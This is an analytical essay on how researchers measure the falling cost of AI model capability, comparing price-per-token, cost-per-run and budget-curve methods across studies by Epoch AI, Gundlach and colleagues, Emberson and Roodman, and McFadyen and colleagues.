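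**Batch and fast service.** OpenAI charges half price for batch requests, which suit customers who can wait, and double for a faster service on many models. The same short request to GPT-6 Astra can therefore cost $25, $50 or $100 per million output tokens. An analyst can use either service to compare two models, provided both are priced on the same one. The last two rows of the table show the result of mixing services, which an analyst could do without noticing if an old figure came from a batch run and a new one from the standard price list.

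**Tokenizers.** Developers sometimes change their tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between models. If a new tokenizer cuts the same page into 30% more tokens and the list price per token stays the same, the page costs 30% more, but a price-per-token series shows no change. Cost per task includes the increase, provided that each model's token count comes from its own seller. An analyst who counts the tokens once and reuses the count for every model would miss the increase.

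**Choice of seller.** Gundlach and colleagues used the lowest available price, which approximates the least a buyer could pay, though the cheapest host may be slow. In a few cases the lowest input and output prices came from different companies, so no buyer could have had both, but the effect on costs was negligible. Zhu instead follows one sales channel for each provider, because switching between channels would show price changes that no seller had made. One model in the data had three prices at its release: the developer's discounted launch price, the standard price that a data company had recorded, and the prices of resellers.

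The cheapest host also does not always give the lowest cost per answer. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions, so they sometimes cost more per question despite a lower token price.

Gundlach and colleagues excluded listings with a price of zero as promotional offers. This is sensible because a zero price doesn't reflect the cost of the service, and zero has no logarithm. Promotional prices above zero are harder to spot. OpenAI's price list describes GPT-5.6 Sol's $4 input and $20 output prices as promotional, available at least through November 21, 2026. An analyst who treated them as permanent would record a price fall now and perhaps a rise later.

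Gundlach and colleagues also removed price rises, which they attributed mostly to cheap hosts dropping old models. That is defensible for tracking technical progress, but buyers who still depended on an old model did face the higher price. Removing only the rises can also make the decline look a little steeper.

**Archived prices.** Sellers' pages show today's prices, so researchers recover older ones from the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. Gundlach and colleagues took most of their price history from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and records their prices, as did Zhu. Gundlach and colleagues could not load many of the archived pages, and they warn that six-month gaps could distort the estimated rate of price decline. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in such a gap, and researchers can't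 tell from the data when in the gap they fell.

Zhu parsed data hidden in the code of the archived pages to get monthly prices that were missing from the visible tables. Zhu recorded 601 gaps and left them unfilled. The 40 prices Zhu checked by hand were all correct, but they came from current pages, so the check does not show whether the archived prices are accurate. Zhu collected the August 2026 prices live, and 462 of the 3,208 models in the data appear only in that month. Zhu ended the main estimate in July so that this change of source would not be mistaken for a change in the market.

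The data on token counts have a worse gap than the data on prices. Zhu's cost per task uses token counts that Artificial Analysis measured in July or August 2026, and 66% of the observations apply those counts to earlier months. This assumes that a model used as many tokens in 2025 as it did in mid-2026, which is one reason Zhu could not determine from the index whether the price of a completed task fell.

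Token prices leave out some of what a task costs. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and also bills for the tokens the model reads from the results. Twenty searches would cost 20 cents in fees, over four times the token cost of the GPT-5.2 attempt priced earlier.

Models that run on the user's own or rented hardware have no token price. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies small models that can call larger ones for help, adds the list price of those calls to the cost of renting a chip at $3.49 an hour. At 1,000 tokens a second, the rental comes to 97 cents per million tokens, and at half that speed the cost doubles. The cost per token also depends on how busy the chip is.

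Studies usually leave out the cost of checking whether an answer is right. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026), for example, excludes the cost of using GPT-5.5 to judge the results. Human checking usually costs far more than that. Checking costs affect the comparison between two models even when their success rates are the same. If human checking cost $1 per FrontierMath answer, an attempt would cost $1.65 with o4-mini and $1.24 with GPT-5.2, so the cost would fall 1.3-fold instead of 2.7-fold. Software can mark FrontierMath answers, but much paid work has no such automatic test, so a fall in token costs may barely change the total.

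## Tracking the cost of a constant level of capability

Most studies track the price of a fixed level of capability over time with some form of the threshold method, which follows the price of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen benchmark score. Published estimates of the price decline range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. Part of that range reflects real differences between tasks. Much of the rest comes from which score and dates the analyst chooses, and whether they measure the price per token or per finished answer.

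### The method, step by step

The analyst chooses a benchmark and a score on it, then goes through the models in order of release. A model goes on the list if it reaches the score and costs less than every model already listed. A price cut on an old model counts as a new entry. The result is a series of record low prices for that score. Finally the analyst fits a straight line to the logarithm of those prices:

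ln(P) = a − r·t

Here P is the price, t is the time in years since the first entry, and a is the fitted log price at the start. The slope r is the log rate, so the price falls by a factor of e^r a year. A price that falls by the same percentage every year is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Cottier and his colleagues at Epoch AI also fitted a straight line to the prices themselves, but the fit was much worse.

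Their best-known example takes GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond as the threshold. Six models set record lows:

| Release | Model | Score | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
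| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

The table omits many models that scored above 33%. Claude 3 Opus, for example, came out in March 2024 at $30, when Mistral Large already scored above 33% at $6.

The fitted line drops from $53.03 to 8 cents in 640 days, which is a log rate of about 3.7, or a factor of 40 a year. The actual prices do not follow the line closely. They fell 2.5-fold in the first eight months and 115-fold in the next six, including a twelvefold drop in a single week between Mistral Large and Claude 3 Haiku. Then they barely moved for the rest of 2024. With a series like that, the yearly rate depends on details that look harmless. Recalculating from the published prices gives these results:

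- A line through the six rounded prices falls 43-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's 40.
- Dividing the first price by the last, and spreading the fall evenly over the period, gives 27-fold a year.
- A line that stops at Gemini 1.5 Flash, in May 2024, falls 76-fold a year.
- A line through the lowest available price on one day of each month falls 90-fold a year.

The monthly version differs because it weights each price by how long it lasted. The published method counts Mistral Large's price, which was the lowest for one week, as much as GPT-4's, which was the lowest for almost eight months. Both choices are valid, so a single yearly rate from such data is accurate to within perhaps a factor of two or three.

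### Price per token: Epoch AI in 2025

Cottier and colleagues applied the method to six benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, MMLU (general knowledge), two sets of mathematics problems, HumanEval (short coding exercises) and Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers. Whenever a model set a new record on a benchmark, its score became a threshold. They priced models at the three-to-one blend of input and output tokens, using the developer's own price or, if there was none, the median price among hosts. They reported a trend only if at least four models had set record-low prices.

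The resulting rates run from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50. Epoch AI's fitted prices imply that the slowest trend was coding at the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which fell from $3.25 to 12 cents per million tokens in eighteen months. The fastest was GPQA Diamond at GPT-4o's level. The other GPQA thresholds show how unusual it was:

| GPQA Diamond threshold | First model to reach it | Record lows | Fall in price | Period | Implied yearly rate |
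|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | GPT-4 | 6 | $37.50 to $0.12 | 21 months | 40-fold |
| 50% | GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | $15.00 to $0.12 | 13 months | 47-fold |
| 53% | GPT-4o | 4 | $7.50 to $0.12 | 7 months | 870-fold |
| 56% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | $6.00 to $0.18 | 7.5 months | 250-fold |

The 900-fold yearly fall in the price of a given GPQA score extrapolates from a 62-fold fall over seven months. The yearly figure also depends on Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft that only just qualified with a score of 53%. Without it, two slightly later models, DeepSeek-V3 at 48 cents and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 18 cents, would have set the last record lows, and the fitted rate would have been about 150-fold a year.

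Epoch AI puts the standard error of its GPQA scores at about 3 percentage points, and 33 of its results differed from those of Artificial Analysis by 2.9 points on average. Scores of 50%, 53% and 56% are therefore barely distinguishable, yet the fitted rates at those thresholds are 47, 870 and 250. The rate at the 33% threshold is less sensitive to such errors. Epoch AI had no direct GPQA result for the original GPT-4 and assumed that it matched a slightly later version. If the true score had been 36%, Claude 3 Haiku would have dropped out, but the fitted rate would still have been about 41.

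How fast the cost of a constant level of capability falls depends on the benchmark as well as the score. On Epoch AI's fitted prices, the cost of matching the original GPT-4 fell about 16-fold a year on MMLU, 36-fold on HumanEval, 40-fold on GPQA Diamond and 77-fold on Chatbot Arena. Claude 3 Haiku matched GPT-4 on GPQA in March 2024 for 50 cents, but it scored 71% on MMLU against GPT-4's 86%. A buyer who needed GPT-4's general knowledge still had to pay $15 for GPT-4 Turbo, thirty times as much. On HumanEval, an update to GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4's score three months after GPT-4's release, at less than a tenth of the price, but few users at the time would have agreed that the older line of models had caught up with GPT-4. Any claim about "the price of GPT-4-level performance" therefore needs to name the benchmark.

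Cottier and colleagues excluded reasoning models because comparing token prices would understate what those models cost to use. That was sensible in early 2025, but it removed the models that were then setting most of the new records. The number of tokens used by the remaining models might also have changed over time, so Cottier and colleagues estimated six trends from the actual cost of running the tests. The largest disagreement was between a 200-fold yearly fall in cost and a 400-fold yearly fall in price per token. In natural logs, these rates are 5.3 and 6.0, so accounting for token counts lowered the rate by only about an eighth.

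They also found that prices fell faster in the later data. When they excluded models released before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. They did not claim that the faster decline would last, and their data, which ended in February 2025, could not show whether it would.

### Cost of a benchmark run: Gundlach and colleagues

Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of a whole benchmark run instead of the price per token, which let them include reasoning models. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on AIME problems and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software. The interval around the SWE-bench Verified estimate includes no decline, so the cost of a given score on that benchmark may not have fallen.

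They put the overall pace closer to 10 than to 1,000, and note that this agrees better with Erol and colleagues' result for the cost of a right answer on the 2024 AIME than with Epoch AI's earlier rates. They attribute the gap partly to the unit they priced and the period they covered.

Measuring cost per run instead of price per token explains little of the gap for the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, because in Epoch AI's own check, costs fell almost as fast as token prices. It should matter much more for the reasoning models that Gundlach and colleagues added, which use many times more tokens.

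The effect of the study period is harder to see. If prices fell faster after January 2024, a study that starts in April 2024 should find higher rates, not lower ones. But the table for GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA shows that the price had already fallen from $37.50 to 50 cents by April 2024. It then fell to 12 cents by December, a rate of only about eightfold a year, not far from the 5.3 that Gundlach and colleagues measured. The earliest and largest fall for that score came before their study period. Prices for newer scores were still going through their largest falls, which pushed up Epoch AI's median.

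Another result from Gundlach and colleagues fits this reading. They sorted models into bands of similar benchmark score and fitted a trend within each band. The cost fell by a factor of 31 a year in the top band and 1.7 in the lowest. Over nineteen months, those rates would make the top band's scores about 230 times cheaper and the lowest band's 2.3 times cheaper. Models had reached the lowest band's scores well before the data began, so competition had probably already driven down the price of those scores.

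The study covers only nineteen months, a short period for a trend, and gaps of up to six months in the archived prices make the trend less certain. Splitting the models into bands leaves fewer data points in each. Capability is also only roughly constant within a band, because newer models may cluster near its upper edge. The study would then understate the fall in price, since buyers would also be getting slightly higher-scoring models.

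### Price along the whole curve: Emberson and Roodman

Both earlier studies treat each model, or each of its effort settings, as a single point with one score and one price. This can overstate the price of reaching a threshold when a model scores well above it. Suppose the threshold is 75% and the first model to pass it scores 85% at 4.9 cents a question. The threshold method records 4.9 cents as the price of 75%, though the same model might have reached 75% for much less.

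Emberson and Roodman's report, which Epoch AI presented to its readers on 28 September 2026 as a price "falling 13x year over year", avoids this by rebuilding each model's whole score-spending curve. They simulate token budgets, asking what the model would have scored if its answers had been cut short. The idea is easiest to follow with invented numbers. A model charges $10 per million output tokens and faces 100 questions. It gets 50 right after 500 tokens each, 25 right after 2,500, and 10 right after 10,000. It works for 20,000 tokens on each of the last 15 and gets them wrong. If the analyst treats any answer that would have run past the limit as a failure, and charges for the tokens up to the limit, the one run gives three points on the curve:

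| Token limit per question | Score | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.75 cents |
| 4,000 | 75% | 1.9 cents |
| None | 85% | 4.9 cents |

The price of a 75% score is 1.9 cents. If a later model scores 76% at 1 cent, the price has fallen 1.9-fold. An analyst who had only the earlier 85% result, at 4.9 cents, would have reported a 4.9-fold fall. A study that uses a single result for each model can overstate or understate the fall, depending on how far each model's score exceeds the threshold.

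Simulating a token limit gives the model no chance to plan for it. A model that knew it had 1,000 tokens might skip the long derivation and give its best guess, which would sometimes be right. The simulation counts those questions as wrong, so it probably understates how well models do under small limits.

According to Pplware, the report covers five benchmarks with data from 2023: OTIS Mock AIME, FrontierMath's three lower tiers, GPQA Diamond, a set of chess puzzles and a set of puzzles based on unfamiliar games. On average, the cost of a given score fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell most slowly on the two sets of game puzzles, at 39% to 43% a quarter, or seven- to ninefold a year. On the mathematics benchmarks it fell 50% to 52% a quarter, or 16- to 19-fold a year.

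The cost of reaching a given score falls more slowly as the score gets older. Averaged over the five benchmarks, it falls 66% a quarter just after some model first reaches the score and 32% a quarter two years later, equivalent to 75-fold and about fivefold declines a year. If the log rate declined evenly between the two, the cost would fall about 37-fold in the first year and ninefold in the second. The slowdown is clear on three of the five benchmarks.

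This goes a long way towards reconciling the studies:

| | Epoch AI, 2025 | Gundlach and colleagues | Emberson and Roodman, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they priced | A million tokens | A whole benchmark run | A score on a simulated budget |
| Reasoning models | Left out | Included | Included |
| Benchmarks | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Data | November 2021 to February 2025 | April 2024 to November 2025 | From 2023 to 2026 |
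| Yearly fall | 9- to 900-fold, median 50 | 4.7- to 11.7-fold | 13-fold on average |
| Where it is fastest | Trends that start after January 2024 | Highest scores | Newly reached scores |

The average rate of price decline across many benchmark scores depends on how many of those scores models reached only recently. Epoch AI's extreme 2025 rates come from scores that models had first reached only months earlier, while the slowest band in Gundlach and colleagues' study consists of scores that had been cheap for some time. Two analysts could study the same market in the same year and correctly find a 5-fold or a 50-fold decline, depending on which scores they included.

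The reason new scores get cheaper so quickly is less settled. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first developer to reach a score can charge a premium until competitors catch up, but they did not test this. Hindustan Times points out that if the premium is the reason, the price is falling faster than the cost of producing the answers. Another possibility is that the first models to reach a score rely on very long reasoning, and their successors need much less of it. Rebuilding the curve reduces this effect but does not remove it, because the first model to reach a score often has to run near the top of its own curve.

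It is also hard to separate the effect of a score's age from that of its difficulty. With three years of data, the only scores that are two years old are those models reached by about the autumn of 2024, before reasoning models were common, and these are the easier ones. Their price may fall slowly because they are old, because they are easy, or because a buyer always has to pay for the model to read the question, which sets a minimum price. Data from 2027 and 2028 should help, since the difficult scores of 2025 and 2026 will be two years old by then.

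Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes a chart on which the price of AI falls by a factor of hundreds of thousands in five years. A 13-fold yearly fall gives a factor of about 370,000 over five years, but the data begin in 2023, and Epoch AI extended the line further back using the later trend and outside research. Over the three years with data, the same rate gives a factor of about 2,200. Emberson and Roodman also acknowledge that they are comparing a changing mixture of services with market prices for more uniform products such as electricity and batteries. The series for those products cover decades, while the AI series covers mostly recently achieved scores, which get cheaper fastest.

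### From o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna

Emberson and Roodman illustrate the trend with one score on GPQA Diamond, 75% on their scale or 81.25% of questions right. OpenAI's o3 reached it at an average cost of 30 cents a question. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, later did the same for $0.0004. Pplware gives the fall as 725-fold. (The rounded prices give 750.)

The time between o3 and Luna is uncertain because sources disagree about when o3 was released. Pplware gives 31 January 2025 and says that Luna matched o3 less than 18 months later, but Epoch AI's list of models gives 16 April 2025. The January date probably belongs to o3-mini, a smaller model. The price also suggests that the model Luna matched was o3. At o3-mini's $4.40 per million output tokens, 30 cents would buy 68,000 tokens for a single multiple-choice question, which is hard to believe. April is therefore the better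 starting date.

Willison (2026) recorded on 30 July that OpenAI had cut Luna's price to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The input price had been $1, the same as for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, so it fell by 80%.

Whether the example uses the price before or after the cut makes a large difference. Suppose a GPQA question with its four options and instructions takes 250 input tokens. At the new prices, reading it costs $0.00005, and the remaining $0.00035 pays for about 290 output tokens, enough for a short line of reasoning and an answer. At the old prices, reading it would have cost $0.00025. If the output price was also five times higher, at $6 per million tokens, the remaining money would have paid for only 25 output tokens, hardly a sentence. Luna could conceivably answer four in five doctoral-level questions with almost no written reasoning, but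 the example much more likely uses the price after the cut.

On that assumption, the 725-fold fall splits into two parts:

- Changing from o3 to Luna at its original price made the score about 145 times cheaper, from 30 cents to roughly 0.2 cents a question.
- The price cut on Luna made it five times cheaper again, to about 0.04 cents.

On a logarithmic scale, the cut accounts for about a quarter of the fall. It didn't change the model, which answered the same questions with the same number of tokens the day before and the day after. That makes no difference to a buyer whose bill falls fivefold, but it matters to someone who wants to know how fast the technology is improving. According to the announcement Willison quotes, one set of software improvements cut the cost of serving models by 20%, which would justify a 1.25-fold price cut. OpenAI may have found other savings, or it may have decided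 to earn less on each token. The threshold method doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it records only prices.

The annual rate also depends on the dates chosen. A 725-fold fall from April 2025 to the end of July 2026 is about 170-fold a year, while starting from January 2025 would give about 80-fold. Both are far above the report's average of 13-fold a year, which would have made the score 27 times cheaper over the fifteen months from April 2025. This is an unusually fast case that starts when the score had only just become achievable and ends just after a large price cut.

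OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* makes a more modest claim about the same model. It states that Luna performs about as well as the leading models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task, which is a 17-fold fall in a year. OpenAI made this comparison itself, on tasks it chose, but the result is closer to Emberson and Roodman's average than to their example.

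### Always buying the cheapest

The threshold method assumes a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model on the day it appears. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that real customers do not do this and so save less. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, a customer who needed GPT-4's score on GPQA in June 2024 and bought only from OpenAI would have paid $7.50 per million tokens for GPT-4o. That was 58 times the price of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which reached the same threshold for 13 cents. A month later OpenAI released GPT-4o mini at 26 cents, which reduced the difference to a factor of two.

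Over the whole period, the loyal customer's price fell about as far as the market's, but later. This will often happen where sellers compete closely. When prices fall this fast, a loyal customer still pays more during the delay, especially just after a rival's launch. Switching also costs money, because a business has to rewrite its instructions and retest its software for each new model. A customer who spends a few hundred dollars a month on tokens may reasonably ignore a 58-fold saving if switching would take an engineer a week.

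Choosing the cheapest model that reaches a threshold also favors models that scored high by luck. Suppose ten cheap models would each score 50% on a very long version of a test, and the threshold is 53%. If the real test has a standard error of 3 points, each model has about a 16% chance of reaching the threshold by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is 82%, in which case the analyst records its low price as the price of a 53% score. Because the method keeps the lowest price ever seen, one lucky result stays in the series until a cheaper model reaches the threshold. Lucky results become more likely as the number of cheap models on sale grows, so this growth could account for part of the measured fall in price. Training to the test also tends to exaggerate the fall.

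Requiring a model to clear the threshold by a margin, say twice the standard error, would exclude most models that pass by luck, but good cheap models would also enter the series later. An analyst can instead repeat the estimate with thresholds a few points higher and lower and report the range. On Epoch AI's GPQA data, this would have put estimates of 47-fold, 870-fold and 250-fold side by side, and readers would have been less likely to take the largest as the pace of the whole market.

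## Tracking the capability a constant budget buys

The threshold method's price and score data can also show how quickly scores rise at constant spending. An analyst can exclude models that cost more than a set budget, or control for spending with a regression. Gundlach and colleagues did both.

### Capping the cost

To apply a budget cap, an analyst picks the most that a run may cost, drops every model above that amount, and records the best score so far among the rest. The result is a staircase that rises whenever a new model, or an old one after a price cut, sets a record under the cap. Take five invented models released during one year:

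| Month | Model | Cost per question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | A | 20 cents | 60% |
| April | B | 0.8 cents | 45% |
| July | C | 60 cents | 75% |
| October | D | 0.9 cents | 58% |
| December | E | 8 cents | 74% |

Without a cap, the record rises from 60% in January to 75% in July and stays there. Under a cap of 10 cents a question, it starts at 45% in April and reaches 58% in October and 74% in December. Under a cap of 1 cent, it reaches 58% by December. At that point, the 10-cent record is one percentage point below the uncapped record, and the 1-cent record is two points below the uncapped record from January.

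Gundlach and colleagues plotted staircases like these for April 2024 to November 2025. On GPQA Diamond, progress under a cap levelled off and was slower under lower caps. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, the cap made little difference. At one point on AIME, models that cost $0.10 to run were only about three months behind models that cost $1.00.

The gap between two staircases at one date is a poor basis for a yearly rate of price decline, because it depends on which models had recently come out. A three-month lag would imply that prices fell tenfold in a quarter, or 10,000-fold in a year, but the measured rate on AIME was nearer tenfold a year.

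A cap also removes whole models. If testers ran a model only at high effort and it cost 11 cents a question, it is left out of the 10-cent series, though it might have set the record at medium effort. The series can then jump because someone runs that extra test. One solution is to apply the cap to completed runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents that attack and defend computer systems, does this on the defence benchmark BOTS v1. An attempt loses all its points once its total cost, including paid web searches, passes 80 cents. The capped and uncapped results use the same model, test and recorded work, so they differ only in the cap.

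On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, agents solved more as the budget per attempt rose. On BOTS v1, a different kind of security test, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score but spent less than some lower-scoring agents. The agents couldn't plan for the budget cap, as was also true with Emberson and Roodman's simulated token limits.

An analyst also has to decide whether the cap applies to each question or to the average across questions. Under an average cap of 10 cents, a model can spend 1 cent on easy questions and 50 cents on hard ones. METR points out that the two kinds of cap give different curves. Most buyers face something closer to an average cap, but a cap per question is easier to enforce.

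Some testers keep the cap low so that an old test remains useful for ranking models. According to METR, AISI found that without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded on its cyber tasks too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Scores under a low cap are weak evidence of what the models can do with more money.

### Regressing scores on time and cost

A cap uses only the record-setting models below it. A regression uses the whole sample. Gundlach and colleagues fitted two equations to the same data:

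logit(s) = a + g₀·t

logit(s) = a + g·t + b·log(x)

The second equation has the same form as the earlier one for the best available curve, with x now the cost of running the benchmark. The coefficient g is the yearly gain in logits at constant cost, and b is the gain that goes with higher spending. The new coefficient, g₀, is the yearly gain without holding cost constant. If g is much smaller than g₀, much of the apparent progress came with higher spending.

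Their main sample contains models on the Pareto frontier, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. It gives these results:

| Benchmark | Price records | Yearly gain, ignoring cost (g₀) | Yearly gain at constant cost (g) | Gain from tenfold spending (b) | Score a year after 50%, at constant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 66% |
| AIME | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 1.50 | 90% |
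| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 71% |

About half of the yearly gain on GPQA Diamond disappears once cost is held constant, compared with about 15% on AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench figure is weak because adding cost to the equation lowers the time coefficient by only 0.21, while the coefficient's standard error is 0.33 with cost and 0.57 without it. The drop could easily be chance.

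The paper also reports that the record on GPQA Diamond rose 48% faster than the cost-adjusted trend. This is nearly the same number as before, but it comes from a different comparison, between the record-holders' trend (1.00) and the cost-adjusted trend (0.68). The corresponding figures for AIME and SWE-bench Verified are 14% and 12%.

Tenfold spending goes with 1.5 more logits on AIME but only 0.57 on GPQA Diamond. The gap between g₀ and g is still larger for GPQA Diamond because spending rose faster there. In any least-squares fit of this kind, that gap equals b times the yearly rise in log cost within the sample. For GPQA Diamond, dividing the gap of 0.62 by b, which is 0.57, gives 1.09, so costs in the sample rose about twelvefold a year. The same calculation gives only about twofold a year for AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding gained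 more from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and does not directly make it more expensive to run.

In the regression, a buyer with a tenth of the money reaches a given score b/g years later on average, or about ten months later on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified and eight months later on AIME. The three-month gap between the AIME staircases was therefore unusually short.

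The method fails when the sample contains only record-holders. GPQA Diamond has seven and each of the other benchmarks has five, and newer ones usually cost more, so a regression can hardly separate the effect of time from that of cost. On GPQA Diamond, adding cost to the equation changes nothing. On AIME, it raises the time coefficient from 2.5 to 3.3 and gives cost a coefficient of −1.5, as if spending ten times as much made a model far worse. To separate the two effects, the regression needs cheap models from late in the period and expensive ones from early in it.

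Even in the larger sample, b comes from comparing different models. A model that costs ten times as much is often larger or comes from a developer with better data, so a buyer who pays for ten times more reasoning from one model might gain more or less than 0.57 logits.

### Why the direction of the regression matters

The second equation also implies a price trend, a yearly fall by a factor of 10^(g/b) at a constant score. For GPQA Diamond, g/b is 0.68/0.57, or 1.19, which gives a 16-fold fall. But Gundlach and colleagues also regressed price directly on score and time, and that gave 5.3-fold from the same 53 records. They did not publish the inverted figures, which follow from their coefficients:

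| Benchmark | Yearly price fall, price regressed on score | Yearly price fall, score regression inverted |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 16-fold |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 29-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 17-fold |

The inversion assumes that the price logarithm in the score regression is base 10. The published table does not state the base, but it can be determined by reconstructing the price regression from the table's coefficients and R² values (the share of the variation that each equation explains). With base 10, the reconstructed prices fall by factors of 5.4, 12.6 and 4.4 a year, close to the published 5.3, 11.7 and 4.7. Natural logarithms would give 2.1, 3.0 and 1.9.

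The two answers differ on GPQA Diamond. The models in the sample gained 1.30 logits a year, while their cost rose by 1.09 orders of magnitude a year. To turn this into a price trend, an analyst needs to know how many orders of magnitude more spending it takes to gain one logit at a single date.

- The score regression says that one step buys 0.57 logits, so a logit costs 1/0.57 = 1.75 steps. A year's gain would have cost 1.30 × 1.75 = 2.28 steps without progress. Buyers paid only 1.09 more, so the price fell by 1.19 steps, or 16-fold.
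- The price regression puts a logit at 1.40 steps. A year's gain would have cost 1.82 steps, so the price fell by 0.73 steps, or 5.4-fold.

The two prices of a logit differ because cost and date don't explain the scores perfectly. After accounting for the time trend, cost explains about 80% of the remaining variation in GPQA Diamond scores, and 1.40 is 80% of 1.75.

Noise biases the two estimates in opposite directions. Noise in prices makes the score regression overstate the price fall. If the archive recorded one host's discounted price and another's full price for two equally good models, the prices differ but the scores do not, so money seems to buy less than it really does. This flattens the regression line and makes a logit look too expensive. Noise in scores makes the price regression understate the fall. If one of two equally expensive models had a lucky test run, its extra score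 seems to have cost nothing, which makes a logit look too cheap. With noise in both variables, the true rate lies between the two estimates.

That conclusion holds only if the relationship is a straight line and the errors in price and score are independent. The second condition is doubtful for the Pareto sample, because a model that looks cheap and good by luck is more likely to be included. The range is therefore a guide, and the true rate could fall outside it. The geometric midpoint for GPQA Diamond is about ninefold a year, but nothing in the data favors the midpoint over other values in the range.

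The choice of direction matters more here than sampling error. The published 90% interval runs from 2.4 to 11.5 for GPQA Diamond and from 5.3 to 25.9 for AIME. The inverted estimates, 16 for GPQA Diamond and 29 for AIME, fall outside these intervals, although they come from the same records. Only the SWE-bench interval, 0.7 to 32, contains both estimates.

Estimates of the yearly gain at constant price differ by at most a quarter, while estimates of the price fall differ by a factor of about three. If a logit on GPQA Diamond costs 1.40 steps instead of 1.75, the yearly gain drops from 0.68 to 0.52 logits, so a buyer who starts at 50% reaches 63% after a year instead of 66%. On AIME the gain drops from 2.20 to about 2.1, and on SWE-bench Verified from 0.89 to about 0.76.

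### The rising cost of the record

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold per year. These rates are rough because they are based on only five to seven record-holders per benchmark, but the cost rose on all three benchmarks.

The price of any one score was also falling, so most buyers need to know how long a new record will take to fit their budget. Suppose a new record costs three times what last year's record cost at its launch. If prices at a constant score fall fivefold a year, the new record will take about eight months to fall to last year's launch cost. If it costs eighteen times as much, it will take about 21 months. The wait may be shorter, since newly reached scores tend to get cheaper fastest.

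The cost of running GPQA Diamond also rose over the period, even though the sample includes many cheap models. The average for SWE-bench Verified stayed about level, but some models cost thousands of dollars to test. Gundlach and colleagues worry that these costs will slow research, because developers need large numbers of model attempts both to check a change and to train with reinforcement learning. They also expect that only large organisations will be able to afford the best models if the cost of record performance keeps rising faster than prices fall. In 2025 many ordinary consumers could still use the best model on sale.

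### What newer models do with a larger budget

McFadyen and colleagues examined which kind of improvement a constant budget can detect. They ran six models on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. The models came from three successive generations at Anthropic and three at OpenAI, from May 2025 to March 2026. Each run could use 5 to 30 million tokens, far more than usual, and the team added earlier AISI data on hacking challenges. They then split the progress between generations into three parts:

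- *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, which rules out a single lucky success.
- *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens it needs on the tasks within its reach.
- *Reliability* is how often it solves those tasks.

Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, reliability on five, and efficiency on four. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many academic fields, newer models used about as many tokens as older ones on the tasks they could solve. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which could hide an efficiency gain, but the pattern was similar on the tasks that every model could solve.

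The size of the budget therefore matters. As the budget grew on FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early, while later models mostly kept gaining. A comparison at 1 million tokens, a common limit for that test, would miss part of the difference. Raising the limit to 10 million added an average of 11.7 points, though this estimate comes from only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-bench Pro, a software test, raising the limit from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added 0.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range. But their budgets are in tokens, and the same number of tokens can cost different amounts, as with o4-mini and GPT-5.2.

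Measured capability also depends on how a model spends its budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long run solved 42% of the questions on average, while ten shorter runs with the same total budget solved 61%, counting a question as solved if any run succeeded. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the figures were 50% and 78%. On every benchmark, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. An analyst who splits the budget will therefore measure less progress between generations than one who doesn't.

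### The hourly cost of agents

For agents that work on long tasks, a constant budget can mean either a fixed dollar amount per task or a fixed share of what a human would cost to do the task. Suppose a software engineer costs $120 an hour, an old agent does one-hour tasks for $6, and a new agent does eight-hour tasks for $48. Under a $6 cap, the new agent cannot start its eight-hour tasks, so the comparison may show no progress. But both agents cost 5% of what the engineer would, so a cap set at that share would show the whole improvement.

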